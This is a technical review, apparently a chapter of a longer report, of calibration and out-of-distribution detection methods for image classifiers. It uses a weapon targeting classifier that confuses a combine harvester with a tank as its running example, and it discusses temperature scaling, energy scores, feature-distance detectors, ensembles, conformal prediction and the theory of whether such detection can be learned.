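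Hein and colleagues trained networks to assign equal probability to every class when shown images of random noise, including the variants of that noise that produced the highest confidence. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on images of house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. The CIFAR-100 network's average confidence on house numbers stayed at 0.76.

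The remedy worked on unfamiliar inputs that were very different from the training data, but did nothing for those that resembled it. This is discouraging for a target classifier, because many of the objects it could mistake for a tank are other large vehicles.

### Temperature scaling and its limits

Changed conditions are a different problem, because the correct label is still on the list. A network can handle them safely if its confidence falls as its accuracy does. Researchers usually check this with the *expected calibration error*. They group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose half the answers have an average confidence of 95% and are right 85% of the time, while the other half have an average confidence of 65% and are right 60% of the time. The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage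 points, so the error is 7.5 points.

Guo and colleagues found calibration errors of 4 to 10 percentage points in most of the networks they tested. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for a much less accurate five-layer network of 1990s design. Calibration got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, or weakened *weight decay*, which keeps a network's internal numbers small during training.

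The paper recommended a simple fix, *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax. Developers choose the T that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall on labelled images kept out of training. A T above 1 lowers confidence without changing which class comes first. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3.

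Temperature scaling does not separate the tank from the combine harvester in the earlier toy example. With T = 2, the tank's logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and its confidence drops from 0.936 to 0.736. The harvester's confidence also drops to 0.736, because the differences between its logits are the same, and the two confidences are equal at every value of T.

Guo and colleagues also assumed that the images used to choose T come from the same distribution as the images the network will be given later. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested what happens when the distributions differ. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. They tested temperature scaling and several other methods, including an *ensemble*, which averages the outputs of separately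 trained networks.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. With mild distortion, the methods had similarly low calibration errors. With strong distortion, the error after temperature scaling rose considerably but was still lower than with no correction. Ensembles did better, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit.

Good calibration on one set of images doesn't carry over to another, because it means only that a network's confidence matches its accuracy on a particular set. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time in clear weather, and its developers choose T so that its average confidence there is 0.90. In fog it is right only 60% of the time. For the classifier to stay calibrated, its average confidence would have to fall to 0.60. With T fixed, that can happen only if the gaps between logits shrink by the right amount, and nothing in training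 on clear-weather images makes them do so. If the average confidence falls only to 0.80, the classifier is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and no test in clear weather could have revealed it. These figures are invented, but a US Air Force targeting algorithm failed in much the same way when the viewing angle changed.

### Larger pretrained models

Developers now build many image classifiers by taking a network *pretrained* on a very large general dataset and *fine-tuning* it, or training it further, on their own task. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), which compared 180 models, was the first large study to suggest that newer networks no longer followed the old pattern. Vision transformers were both accurate and well calibrated, and their calibration worsened more slowly as distortion increased. In changed conditions, larger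 models were better calibrated than smaller ones. The amount of pretraining seemed to matter little. One network's calibration error after temperature scaling stayed at about 1.8 points whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three more recent designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet and 97 altered versions of it. These networks were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 9.4 points, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with a calibration error of 3.8 points. On a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, calibration errors fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

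Part of this improvement comes from two errors cancelling out. Recent networks are underconfident on familiar images, and changed conditions raise their confidence relative to their accuracy, though by less than in older networks. Temperature scaling on familiar images corrects the underconfidence, which then no longer offsets the effect of changed conditions. Under the strongest distortions, EVA's calibration error was 3.4 points higher with this correction than without it. A developer who follows the standard advice could therefore make such a network less safe in severe conditions, even though every test on familiar images showed an improvement.

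The benefits also shrank outside ordinary photography. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs of skin lesions and distorted the test images, calibration error rose along with classification error in every design, as it does in older networks. They infer that the earlier robustness came from training methods, particularly pretraining on very large amounts of *similar* data. Web photographs look much like the ImageNet test images but hardly resemble radar images, so pretraining on them may help a radar classifier much less.

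The results of Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, are somewhat more encouraging. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as wildlife cameras in new places, mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides with different staining. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated in changed conditions than classifiers trained from scratch, including on the medical tasks. After a further comparison, they attributed the gain to pretraining rather than model size. This seems at odds with Minderer and colleagues' finding about the amount of pretraining. One possible reason is that Minderer and colleagues measured its effect on familiar ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet has so many training images of its own that pretraining had less to add.

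Results from satellite images are much worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports tests of pretrained networks on images with added cloud. At one level of cloud, networks pretrained on satellite images had an average calibration error of 40.0 points, compared with 24.1 for general-purpose ones. Temperature scaling slightly raised the errors, to 40.3 and 25.1. The satellite-pretrained networks did worse even though their pretraining data was more similar to the test images, so similarity alone can't explain which networks benefit from pretraining. However, the researchers trained only a small final stage on top of each network, and full fine-tuning might give better results.

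New methods continue to reduce calibration error. *M-PFT* (2026) describes a way to tune models trained on both images and text. Across four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions, the tuned model had an average calibration error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.9 for the untuned model. *TrustMix* (2026) describes a correction that developers fit using only familiar images. It had the lowest or joint-lowest calibration error on the most severely distorted images in three standard collections. The training method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* also produced better calibration than most of its rivals at every strength of distortion.

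Artificial distortions are an imperfect guide to real changes, though. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) notes that methods that rely on aggressively altering the training images do well on artificial distortions but poorly on real-world data. Its method held up on both, with a calibration error of 2.4 points on a real-world set of tissue slides. Roschewitz and colleagues found that recent methods designed for changed conditions didn't necessarily improve significantly on simpler ones.

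Single networks did benefit in their tests when the calibration images included unrelated photographs of textures, about one for every ten familiar images. But improving calibration in changed conditions often made it worse on familiar images.

### New classes remain a separate problem

For a harvester the confidence should be zero, but with ten classes it can't go below 0.1, because it is the largest of ten softmax values that sum to one. A threshold could still catch the harvester if its confidence were close to 0.1, but in real networks it is often much higher. Ovadia and colleagues showed images of letters to networks trained on digits, and most of the methods they tested gave high confidence. Valdenegro-Toro repeated this kind of test with images of clothing and found that some images always got very low uncertainty, even with a method designed to estimate it.

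Manchingal's alternative lets a network assign belief to sets of classes, such as "tank or truck", as well as to single classes. Belief assigned to the full set of classes represents ignorance, much as high uncertainty does in Kaplan and colleagues' formula. Manchingal reports that this detects unfamiliar inputs better than traditional approaches do. However, the network still has to learn from familiar examples when to assign belief this way, so it may not warn about the harvester.

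Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs either. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) evaluated more than 500 models on real-world tasks and found that accuracy, calibration and OOD detection were largely independent of one another. Fine-tuning large pretrained models, using ensembles and adding training data all raised the study's overall reliability score, which averages these measures with others. Even if a ministry has seen low calibration errors in snow and fog, it would still need separate tests on vehicles missing from the class list, whether the weapon's OOD detector uses the classifier's logits or another signal.

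## How methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs work

Most detectors leave a trained classifier as it is and compute their score from something it already produces, such as its logits. Müller and Hein (2025) explain in *Mahalanobis++* that changing the training is seldom feasible, because the best classifiers usually start from networks pretrained on very large datasets, some of them not public. Other methods change the training or add a second network. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, group methods by the source of their signal: the logits, the network's internal features, an attempt to rebuild the input, or a model that generates examples.

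Developers choose the threshold in much the same way for nearly all of these detection methods. They compute the score for familiar images kept out of training and set the threshold so that 95% of those images score below it. This requires no unfamiliar images, so it doesn't measure how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will miss.

### Scores from the classifier's output

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed one minus the confidence as a baseline against which to compare later methods. It adds almost no computation, and it works to the extent that familiar inputs get higher confidence than unfamiliar ones. Softmax limits how well it works because it turns modest gaps between logits into large gaps between outputs, so the outputs are rarely spread evenly over the classes, even for an unfamiliar input.

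*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises the more basic objection that confidence measures whether a prediction is uncertain, not whether the input came from the training distribution. A typical image that fits a T-62 and a T-72 equally well is flagged for low confidence, even though it is familiar. The combine harvester in the earlier toy example is not flagged, because its confidence is 0.936.

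*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a method that tries to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in two steps. The first step divides the logits by a temperature T, as temperature scaling does, but T can be as high as 1,000. This can change which of two inputs looks more familiar. Suppose there are three classes, and the top logit exceeds the other two by 4 and 4 for input A, and by 3 and 10 for input B. With T = 1, the confidence is 0.965 for A and 0.953 for B. With T = 1,000, it is 0.3342 for A and 0.3348 for B, so B now looks more familiar. At high temperatures the score depends on the average gap between the top logit and the rest, whereas at T = 1 it depends mostly on the logits closest to the top one.

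The second step changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε, in whichever direction raises the softmax value of the predicted class:

altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of log S)

Here S is that softmax value at temperature T, and the gradient shows how each pixel affects it. ODIN then scores the altered image. Liang and colleagues observed that altering the pixels can raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. Temperature alone can't separate the harvester from the tank, so any separation has to come from the pixel changes.

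Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, then tested on the rest of that collection. A weapon's developers have no such sample of the unfamiliar things it will meet. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, object that such tuning is often impossible because unfamiliar inputs are not available in advance. But Liang and colleagues report that the choice of unfamiliar images for tuning ODIN appeared unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) describes a variant that chooses ε without any unfamiliar images.

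It is unclear how much slower ODIN is than plain softmax, because published timings disagree. ODIN needs a backward pass through the network to find the gradient and another forward pass to score the altered image. *PaRCE* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) reports 0.106 seconds for ODIN and 0.0001 for plain softmax. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) reports almost the same time for both, about 7 milliseconds per image. For ODIN, that seems too low to include the extra passes.

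The *energy score* keeps the information that softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, in its simplest form, as

energy = −log Σ exp(logit)

where the sum runs over the classes. Larger logits give lower energy, and a detector flags inputs whose energy is too high.

| Input | Logits | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 10, 5, 5 | 0.987 | −10.01 |
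| Second example | 5, 0, 0 | 0.987 | −5.01 |
| Tank | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | −5.07 |
| Mobile crane | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.402 | −1.91 |
| Combine harvester | 1, −2, −3 | 0.936 | −1.07 |

The first two inputs have the same confidence, but their energies differ by five because every logit differs by five. The log of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the confidence unchanged. In the toy classifier, an energy threshold of −3 would accept the tank and flag both the crane and the harvester. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, in which a familiar photograph had a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a photograph of a house number had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

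Energy helps only if familiar inputs get larger logits than unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training pushes energy down on the training images. However, the training penalty depends only on the softmax values, which don't change when every logit rises by the same amount, so it doesn't determine the energy on familiar images, let alone on unfamiliar ones. This may be one reason results vary so much between networks. Müller and Hein found that energy did far worse than plain confidence on some of them.

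An unfamiliar vehicle that strongly resembles a tank can also have a large tank logit, and therefore low energy. In networks whose logits keep growing with distance from the training data, a very distant input may even have lower energy than any real tank.

### Distance in the network's features

Just before computing the logits, a network computes a longer list of numbers called *features*. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The networks in Sun and colleagues' main experiments had 512 or 2,048 features. When a classifier reduces 512 features to ten logits, two inputs with quite different features can have the same logits. A detector that uses the features can tell such inputs apart, which no score based on logits alone can do.

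The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest class, in units that allow for normal variation. Lee and colleagues first average the features of each class's training images to get a centre, m. They then compute one covariance matrix, C, which records how widely the features vary around their class centres and which of them vary together. For a new input with features z, the squared distance to a class is

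(z − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − m)

and the score is the smallest such value over all classes. Suppose there are two unrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 4 units from the centre along the first feature scores 16 / 4, or 4. An input only 2 units away along the second scores 4 / 0.25, or 16. The second input is nearer by ordinary distance but much more unusual, because that feature hardly varies among familiar images.

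The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that all classes share one covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that, if both assumptions hold, the class probabilities have the same form as those of a softmax classifier. That makes the assumptions plausible but doesn't prove them, since a softmax classifier can work well on features that are not Gaussian. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on features from their own networks and rejected the Gaussian assumption for each class.

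Using one covariance for all classes can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. Suppose two equally common classes have variances of 1 and 9 along some feature, so the shared variance is 5. An input 4 units from the centre of the tighter class would score 16 with that class's own variance, but only 3.2 with the shared one.

Müller and Hein traced another weakness to the *length* of the feature list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In networks where the Mahalanobis distance worked badly, inputs with short feature lists got low scores whether they were familiar or not. Images of a single colour tend to produce weak responses throughout a network and therefore short lists, so the detector often accepted them even though they look nothing like the training data.

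Mahalanobis++ stops the length of a feature list from affecting the score by dividing every list by its length before computing the centres, the covariance and the distances. Features of (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4), for example, both become (0.6, 0.8). Three networks had each accepted too many images from between 5 and 14 of 17 collections of simple synthetic images, and the change removed every failure. It helped little in networks whose features already fitted the assumptions. It also discards any unusual length that might have shown an input to be unfamiliar.

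*Nearest-neighbour* detection drops the Gaussian assumption. Sun and colleagues store the length-adjusted features of the training images and score a new input by its distance to the k-th nearest of them. They set k to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, applied the same method to radar images of vehicles, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like those in training, rather than the usual 5%.

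Storage is the main drawback. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, and storing 2,048 features for each, at four bytes per feature, takes more than 10 gigabytes. A small weapon might not have room for that, but Sun and colleagues got similar results using a random 1% of the images.

They also proved that the method makes the same decisions as an ideal detector built on estimated probabilities. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere in feature space where familiar ones are rare. The features of real unfamiliar vehicles may instead cluster near those of the training vehicles, because many have similar tracks, hulls or engines.

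*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that some unusual training images lie further from the rest than near-OOD inputs do, so a threshold loose enough to accept those images also accepts the unfamiliar inputs. In the worst case, called *feature collapse*, a network maps unfamiliar inputs on top of familiar ones (*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, 2021), so no distance can tell them apart.

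Feature collapse naturally results from training a network only to separate the classes on its list. For example, a combine harvester has a rotating reel at the front that would distinguish it from a tank. But if no training vehicle has a reel, detecting reels doesn't reduce the training penalty, and the network may never learn to do it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that even when useful features exist, only a few of them separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and that developers typically can't tell which ones without unfamiliar examples.

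### Rebuilding the image

A second network can provide a signal that depends less on what the classifier learned. An *autoencoder* compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. If developers train it only on familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the score. Pohland and Tomlin use this error to estimate the probability that an image is familiar, then multiply that probability by the classifier's confidence. If the estimated probability for the harvester image were 0.05, multiplying it by the classifier's confidence of 0.936 would give a combined score of about 0.05.

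A detector that relies on an autoencoder's reconstruction error can miss an unfamiliar object that the autoencoder happens to rebuild well. Pohland and Tomlin gave their encoder the same structure as their classifier to tie the error to the kinds of features the classifier uses, but this makes the encoder and classifier less independent.

A generative model can instead estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution, but Liu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such estimates are unreliable for OOD detection.

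### Disagreement between networks

The ensembles in the previous section average the answers of separately trained networks, but developers can also measure how much those answers differ. *Monte Carlo dropout* gets a range of answers from one network by running it many times, each time with a new random selection of its units switched off.

The usual measure of disagreement is based on *entropy*, −Σ p log p, where p runs over the softmax values. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Suppose an ensemble has two members choosing between "tank" and "truck". The first gives (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.1, 0.9). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.693, while each member's answer has an entropy of 0.325. The disagreement is the difference between these two entropies, 0.368.

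| Members' softmax values (tank, truck) | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same averaged answer for different reasons. In the second row, each member's probabilities are split between the possible answers, which suggests *ambiguity in the data* (aleatoric uncertainty), meaning that the image doesn't contain enough information to choose. In the first row, the members give fairly high probabilities to different answers, which suggests *lack of knowledge* (epistemic uncertainty), meaning that the training data didn't determine the answer and the members learned different ones. More training data of the right kind reduces lack of knowledge but not ambiguity.

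The distinction affects what a weapon should do next. A closer look or a second sensor may be enough to identify the object if the image is too blurred to tell a tank from a truck. But if the object belongs to a class the classifier wasn't trained on, a sharper image won't help the classifier identify it, though it might help a human.

In the third row, the members all classify the object as a tank, and they may all be wrong. They usually share training data and design, so they share the same gaps, and ordinary training does nothing to make their outputs differ on an object that none of them trained on. A harvester could easily produce this result. Pohland and Tomlin found that both ensembles and dropout often gave unfamiliar images high scores. They treat a mismatch between training and deployment as a third source of uncertainty, which these methods tend not to capture. *Trustworthy Machine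 Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents distance in feature space as another way to estimate lack of knowledge, which could flag the harvester even when the members agree.

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the computation and memory of one. Dropout needs only one network but runs it repeatedly, which made it the slowest method that Pohland and Tomlin timed.

### Training with unfamiliar examples

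*Outlier exposure* extends the approach Hein and colleagues used with random noise to a collection of unfamiliar images. Developers add these images to the training data, with a penalty that is lowest when the softmax values are equal. With three classes, the penalty is the average of the negative logarithms of the three softmax values. The harvester's values of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 give a penalty of 2.40, while equal values give 1.10. If the collection includes harvesters, training pushes the classifier's confidence on them down towards one third.

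Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to energy. They choose one limit that the energy of familiar images should stay below and a higher one that the energy of unfamiliar images should stay above. The penalty is the square of the amount by which an image misses its limit. With illustrative limits of −9 and −4, a familiar image at −7 and an unfamiliar one at −6 each miss by 2 and get a penalty of 4. They took their unfamiliar images from a huge collection scraped from the web, after removing those that also appeared in the familiar data.

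*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, sets both limits from energies measured on familiar and unfamiliar validation images. The detector therefore depends on the sample of unfamiliar images both in training and in the choice of limits.

These methods need no extra computation at run time. They assume that what a network learns from the chosen outliers also applies to unfamiliar objects that nobody collected. Liang and colleagues point out that the number of possible unfamiliar images is unlimited, so no collection can cover them all.

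### Adding an "unknown" class

*Open-set recognition* lets a classifier label an input as "none of these". OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced, does this without retraining the classifier. For each class, it averages the logits of correctly classified training images and fits a curve to the largest distances from that average. The curve gives a probability that a new input is too far from the average to belong to the class. OpenMax moves that proportion of the class's logit to a new "unknown" class, then applies softmax to the enlarged list.

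Tanks in the toy classifier typically have logits near 5, 2 and 1, so the harvester's logits of 1, −2 and −3 are some distance from a typical tank's. If the curve gives a probability of 0.9 that the harvester is too far out to be a tank, and OpenMax adjusts only the top class, it moves 0.9 of the tank logit of 1 to "unknown" and leaves 0.1. After softmax, "unknown" gets 0.66 and "tank" gets 0.29, so the weapon does not fire.

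OpenMax assumes that the most extreme training images show where a class ends. It also works from logits, so it can't reject an unfamiliar vehicle whose logits are close to 5, 2 and 1. It takes little computation to run because it fits the curves in advance.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels built to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. Developers take labelled calibration images kept out of training and compute a score for each, which is one minus the softmax value of the correct class. With 99 images and a target of 90%, they use the 90th smallest score as a cutoff. For a new image, they compute the same score for every possible label, and the set contains each label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

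If the cutoff is 0.70, the set contains every label with a softmax value of at least 0.30. The results for the toy classifier are:

| Object | Softmax values (tank, carrier, truck) | Label set |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | Tank |
| Mobile crane | 0.402, 0.329, 0.269 | Tank, carrier |
| Combine harvester | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | Tank |

The guarantee holds however good or bad the classifier is, but it requires the new image to be *exchangeable* with the calibration images, meaning that every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely. The new image's value is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right label. A bad classifier still meets the target, but by returning large sets that are of little use.

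Exchangeability fails when conditions change, because images taken in fog will not rank evenly among calibration images taken in clear weather. For a new class, coverage is zero, because the right label isn't on the list and no set can contain it. If one in ten objects is of a new class and the other nine meet the 90% target exactly, overall coverage falls to 81%. With ten classes, an image whose softmax values are all below 0.30 would get an empty set, which is a useful warning. The harvester would not trigger that warning, because the classifier labels it with high confidence.

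Even for familiar images, the guarantee holds only on average across all of them, so coverage can be higher for trucks and lower for tanks. It also does not apply separately to sets with one label, which are the ones a weapon would most likely act on. Suppose 80 of 100 images get a single label and the other 20 get a set containing every class. The sets with every class always include the right one, so all ten errors the guarantee permits could fall among the 80, an error rate of 12.5%.

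Developers can also apply the ranking idea to an OOD detector's score. If they flag only inputs that score as more unfamiliar than all 99 calibration images, an exchangeable familiar input has at most a 1% chance of being flagged. There is no guaranteed limit on the chance of missing an unfamiliar input.

### The methods compared

The times in this table come from Pohland and Tomlin's tests on images of a lunar landscape. They depend on the hardware and software, so their order of magnitude is more informative than the exact figures.

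| Method | What it measures | Main assumption | Run-time cost | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Confidence | Unfamiliar inputs get lower confidence | 0.1 ms | Confident errors |
| ODIN | Confidence after scaling and a pixel change | Familiar images respond more to the change | 106 ms | Unfamiliar images that respond like familiar ones |
| Energy | Overall size of the logits | Unfamiliar inputs get smaller logits | 0.2 ms | Unfamiliar inputs with a large logit |
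| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest class centre | Gaussian classes with one covariance | 109 ms | Short feature lists (corrected in Mahalanobis++); feature collapse |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to stored training images | Unfamiliar features lie apart | 19 ms, plus storage | Near OOD inputs; feature collapse |
| Ensemble | Disagreement between networks | Members differ where data are missing | 67 ms | Members that agree on a wrong label |
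| Monte Carlo dropout | Disagreement between passes | As for ensembles | 270 ms | As for ensembles |
| Autoencoder (PaRCE) | Rebuilding error and confidence | Unfamiliar images rebuild badly | 27 ms | Unfamiliar images that rebuild well |
| Outlier exposure | Confidence or energy after extra training | The added examples represent later ones | No extra | Kinds of object missing from the examples |
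| OpenMax | Distance from each class's typical logits | Extreme training images mark a class's edge | 1.7 ms | Unfamiliar inputs with typical logits |
| Conformal prediction | A set of labels | Exchangeable future data | Almost none | New classes and changed conditions |

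## Whether unfamiliarity can be detected without knowing what is coming

Mathematically, a detector can't in general work for objects that nobody sampled. It can work under certain assumptions about how unfamiliar objects differ from familiar ones, and much of the disagreement is about whether real images fit those assumptions.

### What the theory asks of a detector

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, considers a learning algorithm that receives only labelled examples of familiar images. In use, it faces a mixture in which an unknown share of the images is unfamiliar. It has to assign each familiar image to its correct class and every unfamiliar image to one extra class, "unknown". Its *risk* is its average loss on this mixture, for instance the share of images it gets wrong.

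In this theory, a situation is a pair of distributions, one of familiar images and one of unfamiliar ones. Detection is *learnable* for a set of situations if one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk in all of them as its training examples increase. In ordinary classification, the set can include every possible distribution, because the training examples come from the same distribution as the later ones. In detection, the training examples carry no information about the unfamiliar distribution, so whether detection is learnable depends on which situations the set includes. Fang and colleagues prove that it is not learnable if the set includes every possible situation.

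### When familiar and unfamiliar images overlap

Overlap between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images is enough to cause this failure. Suppose half of a radar's tank images are sharp and half are smudged. Combine harvesters, which are unfamiliar, produce only smudged images that look exactly like those of the smudged tanks. The detector should accept sharp images, but whether it should accept smudged ones depends on how common harvesters are.

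| Share of harvesters | Errors if the detector accepts smudged images | Errors if it flags them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 45% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |

The training data are the same tank images in both rows, so the algorithm cannot use them to determine which row applies. Any rule it produces will be far from the best one in at least one row.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume instead that the algorithm is given the share of unfamiliar images. Overlap then need not prevent learning, because the goal is the lowest achievable risk, which may be well above zero. If 10% of the images were harvesters, the algorithm would accept smudged images and have a 10% error rate, with every error a harvester accepted as a tank. A detector can therefore count as learnable and still make more errors than a ministry would accept.

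*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that if unfamiliar objects can produce the same images as familiar ones, every detector has some chance of error, even with perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution. For a weapon, this overlap depends partly on the sensor. Two vehicles that look different in a photograph may look the same in a coarse radar image, and only a better sensor or a second source of information can then tell them apart.

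### Why a gap helps

Removing the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images isn't enough to make the task learnable, because unfamiliar images could still lie in the gaps left by a finite training set. Fang and colleagues prove that detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks still can't learn the task in general, unless the number of possible images is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri got a negative result without limiting the kind of detector, which disproved a conjecture from the earlier work.

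The exception technically covers digital images, because there is a finite number of them. But there are 256^4,096 possible images of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 brightness levels, a number with 9,865 digits. Without some assumption that similar images belong together, an algorithm is guaranteed to be right only about the images it has already seen.

The most helpful assumption is that a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar images. Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts an image only if the training data rule out its being unfamiliar. If the minimum distance is known, the algorithm accepts every image within that distance of a training image and flags the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar image, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. Fang and colleagues similarly find that nearest-neighbour detection of far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs succeeds in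 the limit. They say it is an open question whether near OOD inputs can be detected, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap in some near OOD tasks.

Success in the limit can require very many images. Suppose tanks vary in one measurement, from 0 to 10, and the minimum distance is 0.5. The range divides into 20 intervals of length 0.5, so one training image in each is enough to accept every tank. If tanks instead vary in ten such measurements, and the distance between two images is the largest difference in any one of them, there are 20^10 boxes to cover, or about ten trillion. Real tanks would occupy only some of these boxes, because their measurements vary together, but developers may not know how many.

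This is why Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. Detection is *uniformly* learnable if developers can work out before training how many examples will achieve a given accuracy. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the algorithm is sure to reach that accuracy eventually, but nobody can set an upper limit beforehand on how many examples it will need.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
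| No overlap | Not learnable in general |
| A minimum distance | Learnable, and uniformly so if the familiar images fill a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and a smooth density for the familiar or the unfamiliar images | As for a minimum distance |
| No overlap, and familiar images that fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Not learnable with two or more measurements |
| As in the previous row, with a continuous density for the familiar images | Learnable, but not uniformly |

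Developers cannot use familiar images to check any of these assumptions about unfamiliar objects. If they assume a minimum distance of 0.5 and harvesters lie at 0.3, the algorithm accepts the harvesters, and the developers will not find the mistake by testing the algorithm on more images of tanks.

### Many images share one score

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no detector beats guessing on every possible kind of unfamiliar data. A detector reduces each image, which may contain thousands of numbers, to a single score, so many different images share each score. Moving probability between images with the same score turns the familiar distribution into a different one with the same spread of scores. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar images will also flag 5% of images from the new distribution, and the detector's AUROC will be 0.5, the same as guessing.

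This result doesn't establish that every detector misses dangerous objects, because the distributions that the proof constructs may all be harmless. Suppose half the training images show tanks from the front and half from the side, with the same spread of scores in each half. A battlefield with only side views has a different distribution, which the detector cannot detect, but the classifier should still work because it was trained on side views.

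The claim that a classifier "detects unfamiliar inputs" is incomplete until someone specifies which ones. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that every detection score trades performance on some unfamiliar inputs for performance on others. Fang and colleagues, using different mathematics, likewise advise against expecting a detector that works everywhere.

### The likelihood paradox

Generative models seem to offer a way to detect unfamiliar images without knowing in advance what they will show, because a detector could flag any image to which the model assigns a low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this idea with a model called Glow in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more probable image.

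| Training images | New images from the same collection | Images from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | House numbers: 2.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | Handwritten digits: 1.83 |

In both cases the model rated the unfamiliar images as more probable than the familiar ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the average gap between it and a house number is about 3,300 bits. A detector that flagged improbable images would have flagged animals and accepted house numbers. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. The effect was present throughout Glow's training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more probable.

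*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the most probable images need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts because there are vastly more sequences with around ten tails. A detector based on this idea would flag images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low.

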